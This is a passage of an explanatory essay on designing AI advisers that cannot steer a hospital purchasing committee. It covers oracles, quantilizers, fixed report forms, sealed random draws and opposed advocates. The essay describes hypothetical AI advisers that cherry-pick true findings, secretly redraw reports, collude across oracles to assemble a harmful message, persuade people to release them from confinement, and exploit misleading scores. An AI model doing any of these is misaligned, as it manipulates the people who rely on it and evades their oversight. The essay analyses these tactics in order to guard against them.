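Sometimes several predictions satisfy the condition. Suppose nurses put more effort into a device they expect to succeed. Announcing a 20% chance of success might make the true chance 20%, while announcing 80% might make it 80%. Both announcements would be honest, and the choice between them could decide whether the device succeeds. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the *scaffold*, the program around the predictor that selects which answers to release. The scaffold must follow explicit, audited criteria, such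 as preferring the prediction that is less likely to lead to harm. If no prediction satisfies the condition, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

The scaffold also includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm too far above the odds with no answer. This assumes that silence is the cautious option, but in Armstrong's Petrov case, silence would have led to the warning.

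#### The safety bound

Even with an honest target, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident on the way there. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit. They prove that at every step of training

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

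Before training starts, predictors are grouped by their training loss, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short if *C* is assumed to be finite, so the main question is whether *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, a predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental health chatbot might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users to harm them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because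 training gets no signal about consequences and so should not favour the dangerous predictors.

That enormous figure comes from the independence assumption, which Bengio and colleagues use only as an illustration. A single bias, such as giving too much weight to manufacturers' trials, could produce thousands of errors in the same direction without any coordination. They acknowledge in their appendix that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors line up with ways in which predictors with the same loss commonly differ. Neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute a claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

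The bound also offers little protection to a single committee. If the honest probability that the device is good is 0.45, one error of 0.05 is enough to sell the device. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee excludes uncoordinated honest mistakes and covers only harms that would take many errors or very large ones. The guarantee might apply to an adviser that tilted thousands of hospitals towards one manufacturer over several years, unless a shared habit caused the tilt.

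They acknowledge other gaps. They do not show that the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers, or that data collection is free of manipulation. They give only a list of requirements for how to label claims and observations. Their accuracy results hold as data and computing power grow without limit. Their guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, the interaction of several predictors, or the safety of any agent built on top of the predictor.

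### Who chooses the questions and the answers

Someone has to ask a disinterested predictor questions and decide which answers the committee sees. A purchasing manager who wanted the device could ask the predictor 40 questions and pass on only the five most encouraging answers. Every probability in the report would be as accurate as the predictor could make it, but the committee would be no better protected from steering than it was with the original adviser.

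Some of these choices are built into the designs. The counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can score, so a report based on it might cover false alarms and running costs but omit whether nurses feel that the device undermines their judgement. In the Scientist AI design, a component called the Explainer selects a few statements relevant to a question, and the system can show them alongside its probability. Developers train the Explainer to improve predictions rather than persuade readers, but the committee still sees only a small selection of what might be relevant.

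A good predictor could even make steering easier. A separate program could use it to estimate how likely the committee is to buy after reading each of the 658,008 possible reports, then send the report with the highest probability. Hackenburg and colleagues picked their models' most persuasive replies in much the same way. The predictor would be honest and have no stake in the sale, but the more accurate its predictions, the better the program could steer the committee. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor inside a system that has goals of its own.

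Their requirement of explicit, audited criteria is the right response, but it covers only the scaffold, not the people who use it. The hospital would also have to record every question people asked the predictor, including those whose answers never reached the committee. It could forbid questions about how the committee would vote, but this would rule out any guardrail that relied on them. It would also have to settle its list of questions before anyone saw the answers.

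## Fixing the form of the report in advance

Fixing the form of the report in advance limits the adviser's choice of what the committee sees, a choice that even a disinterested predictor would otherwise have. The fewer different reports the adviser could still write within the rules, the stronger this limit is.

### Counting the choices that remain

*Bandwidth* is the number of different messages an adviser could send, measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two messages, and each further bit doubles the number, so a choice among *N* messages is log₂ *N* bits.

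| Rule for the report | Possible reports | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any five of the 40 findings, in any order | 78,960,960 | 26.2 |
| Any five findings, in a fixed order | 658,008 | 19.3 |
| One finding under each of five headings | up to 32,768 | 15.0 |
| Two largest effects each way and the price, "largest" undefined | up to 27 | 4.8 |
| The same, with every term defined | 1 | 0 |

A form that requires one finding each on benefit, harm, price, upkeep and alternatives removes less choice than it seems to. If eight findings are available under each heading, the adviser can still write 8⁵ = 32,768 different reports.

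A stricter form would require the two largest effects in the device's favour, the two largest against it, and the price. That leaves a single report only if the hospital has defined "largest" and how to state the price. Suppose the device cuts a rare complication from 2 patients in 1,000 to 1, and a common one from 200 to 150. The rare complication falls by a larger proportion, but the fall in the common one spares 50 times as many patients. If the adviser can choose among three measures of size on each side, and can give the price as a purchase price, a five-year cost or a cost per bed, it has up to 27 reports to pick from. Even a choice between two reports raised the adviser's sales from about 40% to 64% in the earlier example of tied reports.

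An adviser can also manipulate the report by splitting or merging findings. If it splits false alarms into day alarms, night alarms and alarms during transfers, each may be too small to be included on the form. If it merges several minor benefits, the combined benefit may become one of the two largest. The hospital therefore has to define what counts as one finding before the adviser starts collecting them. It should also fix the wording, for example "*x* in 1,000 patients with the device, *y* in 1,000 without it", because the counts in the table cover only the choice and order of findings, not their wording.

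A long report can leave an AI adviser less room for steering than a short one. A ten-page form leaves the adviser no choice if the evidence determines every entry, while a yes-or-no answer leaves it one bit of choice if it can give either answer regardless of the evidence.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list contains just "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permit only shorter ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke were concerned that a superintelligent system could persuade people to release it from confinement, which it is very unlikely to do with a single "yes".

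Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one earns rewards for answers that people read. The hospital could ask it which of eight wards would gain most from a trial device, a question it can answer in three bits. The hospital could then equip the named ward and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better the named ward did. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest this kind of comparison for choosing research projects. It works badly when answers can be self-fulfilling, since staff who tried harder because the oracle had picked their ward could make almost any choice look right. The best questions are those whose right answer doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the oracle's reply.

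The reward also has to be *episodic*, meaning that the oracle maximizes only its reward for the current answer. Otherwise it could spread a harmful message over several answers that are each safe alone. Separate oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If the designers can't score either half until they have both, the two oracles can each supply half of a harmful message and both earn more reward. Scoring one answer before asking for the next prevents this, but only for questions that break into parts people can verify separately.

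Ordinary advice can add up in the same way. In the coin-flip trial, the coding agent's preferences on method amounted to only four bits, but they predicted most of the final recommendations.

Some models already answer from fixed lists. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) tests "decision models", which take a question with set options and return a probability for each. They were as accurate as general language models and cost less to run, and their answers depended far less on how the question was phrased. But every model changed many of its decisions when the same table of evidence was written in a different way, even though overall accuracy barely changed. Someone preparing the hospital's evidence could therefore try several layouts and keep the one that gave the answer they wanted. To prevent this, the hospital should fix the format of the adviser's input as well as its output.

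### One bit is enough to sell a device

A short list of answers does little to prevent steering when the decision is yes or no. The adviser that sold the device 60% of the time needed only two messages, "favourable" and "unfavourable". Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study senders with a limited number of messages, such as a loan officer who must summarise an investigation as one of a bank's credit grades. The limit doesn't reduce the sender's influence once there are as many messages as actions the reader can take. The committee has two actions, so having more than two messages wouldn't help the adviser steer its decision.

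A limit does have an effect when the committee has more options. Suppose it is choosing among three rival devices or none. The devices have a 20%, 15% and 10% chance of being the right purchase, and the committee will buy one only if it is at least 50% likely to be right. Under Aybas and Turkel's solution, an adviser that wants to sell any of the devices can do so 40% of the time with two messages, 70% with three and 90% with four. But an honest adviser could point the committee to the right device only 20% of the time with two messages, 35% with three and 45% with four, so the limit reduces useful information and steering in the same proportion.

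The hospital should be wary of giving the adviser a field for its overall verdict. The field would carry only one bit, but it could restore all the steering the rest of the form had removed. The hospital could leave the field out or calculate the verdict from the other entries by a published formula.

Limiting the adviser to set words doesn't make its verdict neutral. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports a test in which eight models approved or denied requests, some of which came with an emotional story. The models answered either in free text or in a fixed data format, and the format changed the story's effect on their decisions by only 0.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the stories barely affected the models' decisions in either format, so there was little bias for a fixed format to remove.

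### Writing the form

Norwegian hospitals already use a fixed form for decisions like the committee's. *Developing mini-HTA to support evidence-based decision making in the Norwegian health services* (Arentz-Hansen, Rostad and colleagues, 2026) describes this "mini health technology assessment", which covers effectiveness, safety, ethics, organisation and cost. Hospitals have published more than 140 of them in a public database since 2011.

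The Norwegian Institute of Public Health maintains the form and the hospitals fill it in, so the people who want a device don't decide what the form requires. Because those people often complete it, an independent expert from a comparable institution uses a checklist to verify their work, and both the proposer and the expert declare their interests. The committee could divide the work the same way, with someone other than the adviser's supplier writing the form and an outsider checking the entries.

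Compulsory fields need enforcement. *Trend, application, and reporting of Mini-health technology assessment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 published assessments, 18 of them from China. More than half did not adequately report who had done what, whether anyone had a conflict of interest, or how the assessors had found and analysed their data. Software could block any report with an empty field, but it would have to accept "not known", or the adviser might invent an entry. The form should also distinguish "searched and found nothing" from "did not search". It would also help to include the total number of findings on each side, because a report that lists two effects each way looks the same whether the adviser found 18 on one side and 22 on the other, or 2 and 38.

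The hospital could borrow from US intelligence agencies' rules for expressing uncertainty. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives analysts seven verbal bands of probability, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts must also state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgement in separate sentences, and explain what would change their minds. The bands are too coarse for the committee, whose threshold for buying lies in the middle of "roughly even chance" (45–55%), so the form should require a number.

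Intelligence standards also show the limits of rules that rely on judgement. *Better Together* reports that 15 trained raters used criteria based on these standards to assess 64 analytical reports. Individual ratings were unreliable, and dependable ones required groups of at least three raters. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* raises the concern that constant warnings against overconfidence will teach analysts to hedge until decision-makers learn very little from their reports. An adviser could likewise satisfy a field headed "uncertainties" by burying a clear finding under qualifications.

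### Recording exceptions

Some purchases won't fit the form, so the hospital needs a procedure for departing from it. Clinical trial researchers have the longest experience with such procedures. Before a trial begins, they must record in a public, time-stamped register which outcomes they will measure. This should stop them from reporting only the outcomes that turned out well. They may change the list if they disclose the change and give their reasons.

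*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked how well this works by comparing all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks with their original plans, counting openly declared changes as correct. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new. The team wrote correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two journals rejected every letter, although all five had endorsed the reporting rules.

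Registration made the switching detectable, but checking each trial took between one and seven hours. The hospital can make checking easier by attaching to the report a log that shows each departure from the form, the reason for it, who approved it and whether that person had already seen the findings. The hospital should also show the committee what the unaltered form would have contained.

Registered reports leave less room for such changes. Editors accept a study based on its plan, before the researchers collect any data. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that later changes can only be minor and need an editor's approval, though researchers may add exploratory analyses. According to *Preregistration in practice*, one comparison in psychology found positive results in 44% of registered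 reports and 96% of standard papers. Two comparisons of preregistered studies in general found smaller gaps, 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. These comparisons weren't randomised, and researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, so the format probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, editors who have accepted a paper in advance can't reject it for a disappointing result. Similarly, a committee that approves a report's form in advance gives up the freedom to ask for a different report because it dislikes the first.

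### What readers gain and lose

Forms can help readers understand evidence without pushing them towards a decision. The Drug Facts Box is a one-page table that sets a drug's benefits beside its harms. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* gives the example of the box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The box includes information that a sales leaflet could have left out. It states that the two main trials, taken together, showed no meaningful benefit over a placebo for memory, reasoning or functioning, and it gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding.

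Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 UK residents the same facts about antibiotics or flu vaccination, either in a fact box or as prose. The fact box improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations and recall several weeks later by 0.12, but treatment decisions did not differ.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding free text to an AI system's answer in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to judge whether students had passed a course or whether workers earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw its written explanation. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutrally worded explanation, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that this was because much of the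 increase came from people following wrong predictions. The explanations were sincere, so the experiment doesn't show how much an adviser trying to make a sale could influence people through free text.

Evidence from radiology shows that a fixed form can make a report less useful for making decisions. Biechele, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of structured reporting on interpretability of PSMA PET/CT in prostate cancer*, transferred the findings from 50 free-text scan reports into a template. Two specialists judged that 91% of the free-text reports gave enough information to choose between surgery and conservative treatment, compared with 76% of the structured ones. In one case, the free-text conclusion was that a patient's shrunken metastases no longer showed significant levels of a cancer marker. The template's standard phrase described them as having the raised levels typical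 of cancer, and added only that the levels had fallen.

Other forms have done much better. In *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies*, structured ultrasound reports were 72% complete, compared with 21% for free text. The difference probably depends on how good the free reports were. The free reports in Biechele and colleagues' study came from a department that already followed a standard order and had senior doctors check every report. A capable AI adviser may also write good free reports. If so, the hospital would give up some quality in return for less steering.

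Readers' approval is a poor guide to whether that trade is worthwhile. *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports* (Busch, Marka and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn free-text cancer scan reports into structured ones. The 66 readers rated the structured versions higher on 11 of 12 questions. The eight oncologists, whose treatment decisions depend on such reports, showed no significant preference, though a group that small could have a preference the study failed to detect. The study measured opinions and did not test whether the format affected decisions.

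### Facts that fit no field

The most serious drawback of a fixed form is that it leaves no room for a warning that nobody anticipated. Suppose the adviser learns that the device's manufacturer is close to bankruptcy, and the form has no field for this. If the adviser follows the form exactly, it will let the committee buy a device that no one may be able to repair.

A field for other important findings could remedy this, but it would give the adviser back some of the choice that the form removed. If the adviser can add any one of the 35 findings left out of a five-finding report, or leave the field blank, it has 36 options, or about 5.2 bits. An adviser trying to make a sale could use the field to mention the bankruptcy of a rival's manufacturer but not that of its own supplier.

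It is safer to send such facts, along with every other finding that didn't fit the form, to someone outside the committee, such as the hospital's safety officer. The officer would pass on to the committee every fact that met a written test, such as whether it could make the device unusable or dangerous. The officer could steer the committee too, but the log would record what they held back. When the same kind of fact keeps appearing, the hospital can add a field for it. Norway's hospital form gained a section on environmental impact this way, after municipalities using their own version asked for one. The hospital should make such changes between purchases, because someone who adds a field during an assessment may have seen the evidence, and their choice of field could steer the committee.

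## Binding the adviser to a selection rule or drawing messages at random

A fixed form usually leaves the adviser some choices, such as which of eight findings on upkeep to report. The hospital can remove these choices by binding the adviser to a selection rule, and a random draw is the simplest rule that favours neither decision. How well this works depends on who picks the rule, when they fix it, and how the committee knows the adviser followed it.

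The earlier examples show why the hospital should pick the rule itself and fix it before anyone has seen the findings. Checking that the adviser follows the rule is harder. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study a reader who can see only how often the sender sends each message. Their example has the same numbers as the committee's. Of 100 used cars, 30 are good, and the seller promises to pass all of these and 30 of the 70 bad ones. If the seller would rather keep the good cars, it can fail all 30 and pass 60 bad ones. Buyers see 60 passes either way and cannot detect the swap, so those who foresee it buy nothing.

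A seller that cares only about the number of sales gains nothing from the swap, and Lin and Liu show that any rule is credible for such a seller. A regulator could therefore hold an adviser to its promised rate by counting favourable reports across many hospitals, provided every sale was worth the same to the supplier. With the count alone, the regulator would not detect a supplier that was clearing its stock of a poor device.

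A selection rule doesn't have to be random. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a sender that has many true observations and can pass on only one. If the sender can't commit to a rule, even a small difference in preferences leads it to pass on something close to its most extreme observation when it has many to choose from. A rational reader corrects for the slant, but extreme observations are often a poor guide to the truth, so both sides lose precision. If the sender can commit, it generally does best by passing on the observation closest to its own best estimate. The hospital could likewise ask for the five findings that best represent all 40. But unlike a random draw, this requires judgement about what is representative, which gives a biased adviser room to steer.

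### The arithmetic of a random draw

Suppose a computer draws five of the 40 findings at random, with equal chances. A majority of the five favour buying 40% of the time, as in the earlier example of tied reports, and all five favour buying 1.3% of the time. An adviser trying to steer the decision could produce either report at will. The random draw doesn't push towards either decision, but it is noisy, and because the full evidence is only narrowly against buying, the report often favours it.

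Longer reports reduce the noise slowly. The chance that most of the findings favor buying falls to 31% with 15 findings, 21% with 25 and 4% with 35.

A *stratified draw*, which takes a set number of findings from each of several groups, can do better. Drawing two of the 18 findings in favour and three of the 22 against always gives the right balance, but someone has to label each finding and could mislabel some. Grouping by source avoids this labelling but helps less. If 12 of the 18 trial findings favour the device and only 6 of the other 22 do, as in the earlier example, drawing two from the trials and three from elsewhere still gives a majority for buying 36% of the time.

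How much the committee learns also depends on how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose it knows that good devices have 22 findings in favour and 18 against, and bad ones the reverse. If it starts with a 0.3 probability that the device is good, it would buy only if all five findings were favourable, which would happen about 2% of the time. Its decision would be correct in 70.3% of cases, compared with 70% if it read nothing. If good devices had 30 findings in favour and 10 against, and bad ones the reverse, a committee that followed the majority of the five would be right 91% of the time.

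### Drawing from the best reports

A draw from all 658,008 reports is as likely to pick a useless one as a useful one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer*, which ranks the available actions by a score and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a guarantee that the expected cost of a draw from the best tenth is at most 10 times that of a draw with no ranking (the *base distribution*), and at most 100 times for the best hundredth.

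The proof takes one step. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out, a quantilizer *Q* picks any message *m* at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution *D* does. For any harm *h* that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h(m)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[h(m)]$$

If one report in 1,000 is dangerous in a way the score misses, a random draw from the top-scoring tenth has at most a 1 in 100 chance of picking a dangerous one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but searching hard for the best apple by a faulty measure might end up choosing only among bad ones.

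The guarantee is useful against rare harms, but reports in which most findings favour buying aren't rare. An adviser that ranked reports by their chance of making a sale, then drew at random from the best 40%, would send such a report every time. If it drew from the best tenth, it could send five favourable findings at most 13% of the time, but if it drew from the best hundredth, it could send them every time. The draw therefore adds very little unless the ranking is outcome-blind.

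Carey shows that the guarantee also disappears if the score can miss unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms. The two may cancel out in the base distribution, making it look safe, but ranking by score can then keep the harmful messages and drop the beneficial ones. In experiments with three simulated tasks, Carey gave agents misleading scores, such as one that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. Agents that maximised the score exploited it (the robot fell over), and quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of human players, the strictest quantilizer did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including the only one where the theory offered a guarantee.

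MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the increases in risk multiply. Drawing from the best tenth can make a harmful report up to 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, so a harmful series of three reports could be up to 1,000 times as likely. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. The hospital has an easier task, because an ordinary program can list the possible reports and make the draw.

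### Limiting the adviser to a few bits of choice

The fraction *q* also measures how selective a quantilizer is. Keeping the best half of the reports takes one bit of selection, the best quarter two bits, and the best tenth 3.3. The hospital could set a similar limit by drawing *N* reports at random and letting the adviser send whichever it likes, which gives the adviser log₂ *N* bits of selection.

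The quality column in the table shows how many standard deviations above average an honest adviser gets by picking the best report, if quality follows a bell curve. The last two columns show what an adviser achieves by picking the report most likely to make a sale.

| Reports to choose from | Bits | Quality | Majority for buying | All five for buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 1.3% |
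| 3 | 1.6 | 0.85 | 79% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 3 | 1.42 | 98% | 10% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | almost 100% | 73% |
| All 658,008 | 19.3 | about 4.8 | 100% | 100% |

Quality rises slowly with *N*, the number of draws, because, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states, the best of *N* draws from a bell curve averages at most √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the mean. With eight reports to choose from, an honest adviser gets about 30% of the quality it would get from a free choice, while a steering adviser can already get a majority for buying almost every time. Limiting bits works well against rare, dangerous messages, but in a close yes-or-no vote it reduces the honest adviser's quality much more than the steering adviser's influence.

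### Secret redraws

The same table gives the odds for an adviser that cheats. If the committee sees only the final report, the adviser can secretly draw three reports and have a 79% chance of getting at least one with a majority for buying. Every finding in that report is true, and the report did come from a random draw. With 53 draws, which take software an instant, the adviser has an even chance of getting a report with five favourable findings.

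*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how AI developers could similarly test many versions of a model in private on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and publish only the best one. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the top score by about 50 points.

The adviser can also steer the decision by redrawing a single finding. If it may strike out one finding as unreliable and draw another, the chance of a majority for buying rises from 40% to 57%. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, offer a remedy for a model in which two opposed advocates control separate sets of studies and readers average whatever they see without allowing for selection. An institution assigns each study a share of attention in advance, and the share lapses if the advocate withholds the study. In their example, a fifth of each side's studies report a value of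 9 and the rest report 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only its 9s and the other only its 4s, but readers still arrive at 5 because the first advocate has few studies to show. If the advocates can move unused attention to the studies they do show, readers arrive at 6.5. The hospital could similarly leave a blank where the adviser strikes out a finding. One strike could then turn a narrow majority against buying into a tie, but not into a majority for it.

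#### What a suspicious reader can do

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one experiment and reports the result, but can then run more in private and show only the results it likes. The reader doesn't know how many more the sender can run.

If the committee is rational and can only buy or refuse, this changes little. After a favourable report, the committee puts the probability that the device is good at 0.5, which is enough for it to buy, so the adviser has nothing to gain from further results. An unfavourable report proves that the device is bad, and no true result can undo that. The adviser can still sell the device 60% of the time in some equilibrium.

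Suspicion matters more when there is a middle option. Suppose the committee refuses the device if its probability of being good is below 1/3, tries it on a few wards between 1/3 and 2/3, and equips the whole hospital above that. These decisions are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the adviser. With a prior of 0.3 and full commitment, the adviser's best rule brings the committee to exactly 1/3 nine times in ten, which is enough for a trial. But an adviser who has brought the committee to 1/3 would like to run a secret test and show the result only if it proved the device good. A committee that suspects this will count the absence of proof against the device, so its probability drops below 1/3 and there is no trial. Dai and colleagues prove that in such a case, if the reader's uncertainty about the number of experiments is spread over enough possibilities, the sender does worse than under full commitment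 in every equilibrium. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* is more favourable to the sender, partly because its main result places no limits on what a reader may believe after an unexpected disclosure.

A rational reader also discounts a result if the sender may have tried several times to get it, as in the earlier example of a device tested once or twice. A committee that assumes each report comes from a single draw would not discount the result.

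### When selection helps the reader

A reader who knows how the adviser selects can sometimes learn more from a selected finding than from a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) compares random observations with the highest ones from a larger set. Suppose each finding measures the device's benefit with a bell-curve error whose standard deviation is 1, and the adviser shows the highest of ten. That finding overshoots by about 1.5 on average, but the standard deviation of its error is only 0.59. A committee that subtracts 1.5 gets a more precise estimate than a random finding would give.

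The result depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow an exponential distribution, where large overshoots are more common, the standard deviation grows to 1.24 and the committee does better with a random finding. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, for a single observation, choosing from a larger set always helps if −log *F* is log-concave and always hurts if it is log-convex, where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The hospital would rarely know which of these conditions its errors met.

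In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on selective disclosure with 414 students. A sender saw the colour of an urn, red or yellow, and some lettered balls drawn from it, and could show a receiver some of the balls, with a limit of either one or three. Red urns held mostly high letters and yellow urns mostly low ones. The sender earned more the surer the receiver was that the urn was red. In theory, the receiver learns more when the sender chooses three balls from ten than when the sender has only three to show. The predicted correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess is 0.85 with ten balls and 0.70 with three, because a yellow urn seldom yields three As in ten draws. With 50 balls to choose from, most yellow urns yield three As, and the correlation falls to 0.24.

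Most senders showed their best balls. Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more balls to choose from, but still guessed too high. Requiring senders to use every slot would have changed little, because those with 10 or 50 balls already filled at least 95% of their slots. A hospital would similarly gain almost nothing by requiring exactly five findings.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports another laboratory test, in which a researcher could manipulate a sample to win an evaluator's approval. The researcher's ability to do this benefited evaluators who leaned towards approval or were roughly neutral, but hurt those who leaned against approval. The hospital committee, with its prior of 0.3, leans against approval.

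### Sealing the list and publishing the draw

The hospital can prevent secret redraws by not letting the adviser make the draw. The adviser first numbers the 40 findings and publishes a *cryptographic hash* of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. A random number from a public source, such as a national lottery, then determines which five findings go into the report. Afterwards, anyone can check the list against the hash and repeat the calculation that selected the five.

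The list has to be fixed before the random number is drawn, because people can exploit a draw they can predict. Sørensen (2017) cites evidence from clinical trials that failing to conceal which treatment the next patient will get can inflate a treatment's apparent effect by as much as 41%. An adviser that knew the winning numbers could put the findings it favoured in those positions. It could also seal several lists and reveal the most convenient one, or wait for a lottery that suited it. The hospital should therefore register a single list and name the lottery in advance.

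Logging every draw is a weaker remedy, because the log can miss draws that the adviser made on another machine. Logging works better when the number of draws is capped. Dai and colleagues show that if the reader knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can prove that it has hidden nothing by running that many and disclosing them all. A hospital could use a system that allows exactly three draws and prints all three. A legal duty to report is no substitute for a cap. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials that had to submit their results to the US drug regulator within a year. Only 40.9% met the deadline.

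None of these measures stops the adviser from tampering with the pool of findings. If the adviser leaves eight of the 22 unfavourable findings off the list before sealing it, an honest public draw gives a majority for buying 62% of the time. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models this problem with a sender that can drop any part of its data and a reader who doesn't know how much there was. Cao and Sun avoid it by assuming that the institution registers every study before the results are known and accepts no substitutes, extra entries or split results. The hospital could come close to this by listing the trials, logs and budgets to search before the search begins, and having someone other than the adviser extract the findings. That person could still steer the committee by deciding what counts as a finding.

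### The price of a worse explanation

An adviser that must draw its message at random will often knowingly send a worse explanation than it could have written. Suppose each of 40 findings has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in the adviser's report to a committee. If one finding is that the alarm fails during power cuts, the report will omit it seven times out of eight.

Whether the protection is worth this depends on how much the hospital trusts its adviser. Suppose that, given a free choice, an honest adviser always writes a report that leans the same way as the full evidence, and a steering adviser always writes one that leans toward buying. For this device, a random five-finding report leans the same way as the full evidence 60% of the time, so the draw is better only if the adviser is less than 60% likely to be honest. A random 35-finding report does so 96% of the time, so the draw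 is better unless the hospital is almost certain that its adviser is honest.

For a short report, choosing only part of the content at random makes more sense. The hospital could require the report to include every finding about a risk of death, rank the rest by outcome-blind criteria, and use a public draw to choose among reports that tie or nearly tie. The committee loses little because the reports in the draw are about equally good, and a slight preference for a sale can no longer decide which one is sent.

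## Presenting the strongest case on every side

A random draw can leave out the most important finding on either side, such as the finding that an alarm fails during power cuts. A two-sided rule is meant to prevent this by requiring the strongest case for each side. The hospital can have one adviser write both cases, or it can assign each case to a separate adviser that tries to win.

### One writer or two opponents

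An adviser that writes both cases can steer the committee by arguing one of them badly. Suppose each case has room for five findings. An adviser steering towards a sale could use the five strongest of its 18 favourable findings in the case for buying, then fill the case against with a loose cable, a dull screen and three other minor complaints. The committee would see two equally long lists of true findings and might conclude that the objections to the device are trivial. This is harder to notice than a one-sided report because both sides appear to be represented.

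An adviser whose only job is to argue against the device has no reason to hold back the false alarms, and it has more reason to look for them. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) cite an argument by Dewatripont and Tirole about an employer who can't see how hard investigators work and can pay them only according to the final decision. This employer does better with two opposed advocates than with one neutral investigator, because the advocates either gather more information or cost less. For an AI adviser, effort might mean the computing time spent searching maintenance logs for faults.

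### When opposed advisers bring out the facts

An adviser with verifiable facts will disclose them if the committee treats silence as bad news, but many readers aren't that sceptical. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties is not enough in general to make up for this, but can be when their interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of the condition, full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, whatever the facts are, some sender wants them known.

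*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) gives a short proof for a reader with two options. Let *θ* be the amount by which the device's value to the hospital exceeds its price. If *θ* is positive, the committee and the adviser arguing for the device both want the hospital to buy it, so the adviser can prove the value of *θ* and secure the purchase. If *θ* is negative, the opposing adviser can prove that and stop the purchase. The committee therefore never makes the wrong choice in equilibrium, and it doesn't have to interpret anyone's silence.

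A single adviser can lead the committee into mistakes wherever their interests conflict. If the adviser wants a sale even when the device is worth up to £20,000 less than its price, the committee might wrongly buy when *θ* is between −£20,000 and zero. Adding an opponent removes those mistakes.

The proof assumes that both advisers know the facts and can prove them. If they can misreport at some penalty to themselves, as in the model in *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari 2023), the facts come out only in part and some attempts at persuasion succeed. The two-sided rule therefore works better when claims must also be checkable. Opposition can still help when advisers offer only opinions. *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a model by Krishna and Morgan in which two fully informed experts speak in turn, and the decision-maker always gains something from consulting both if their biases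 are opposed. But opposition isn't always best. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a model by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee in which the reader doesn't know whether each adviser is informed, and may do best with two advisers who share the same extreme preference.

#### Competing over what to find out

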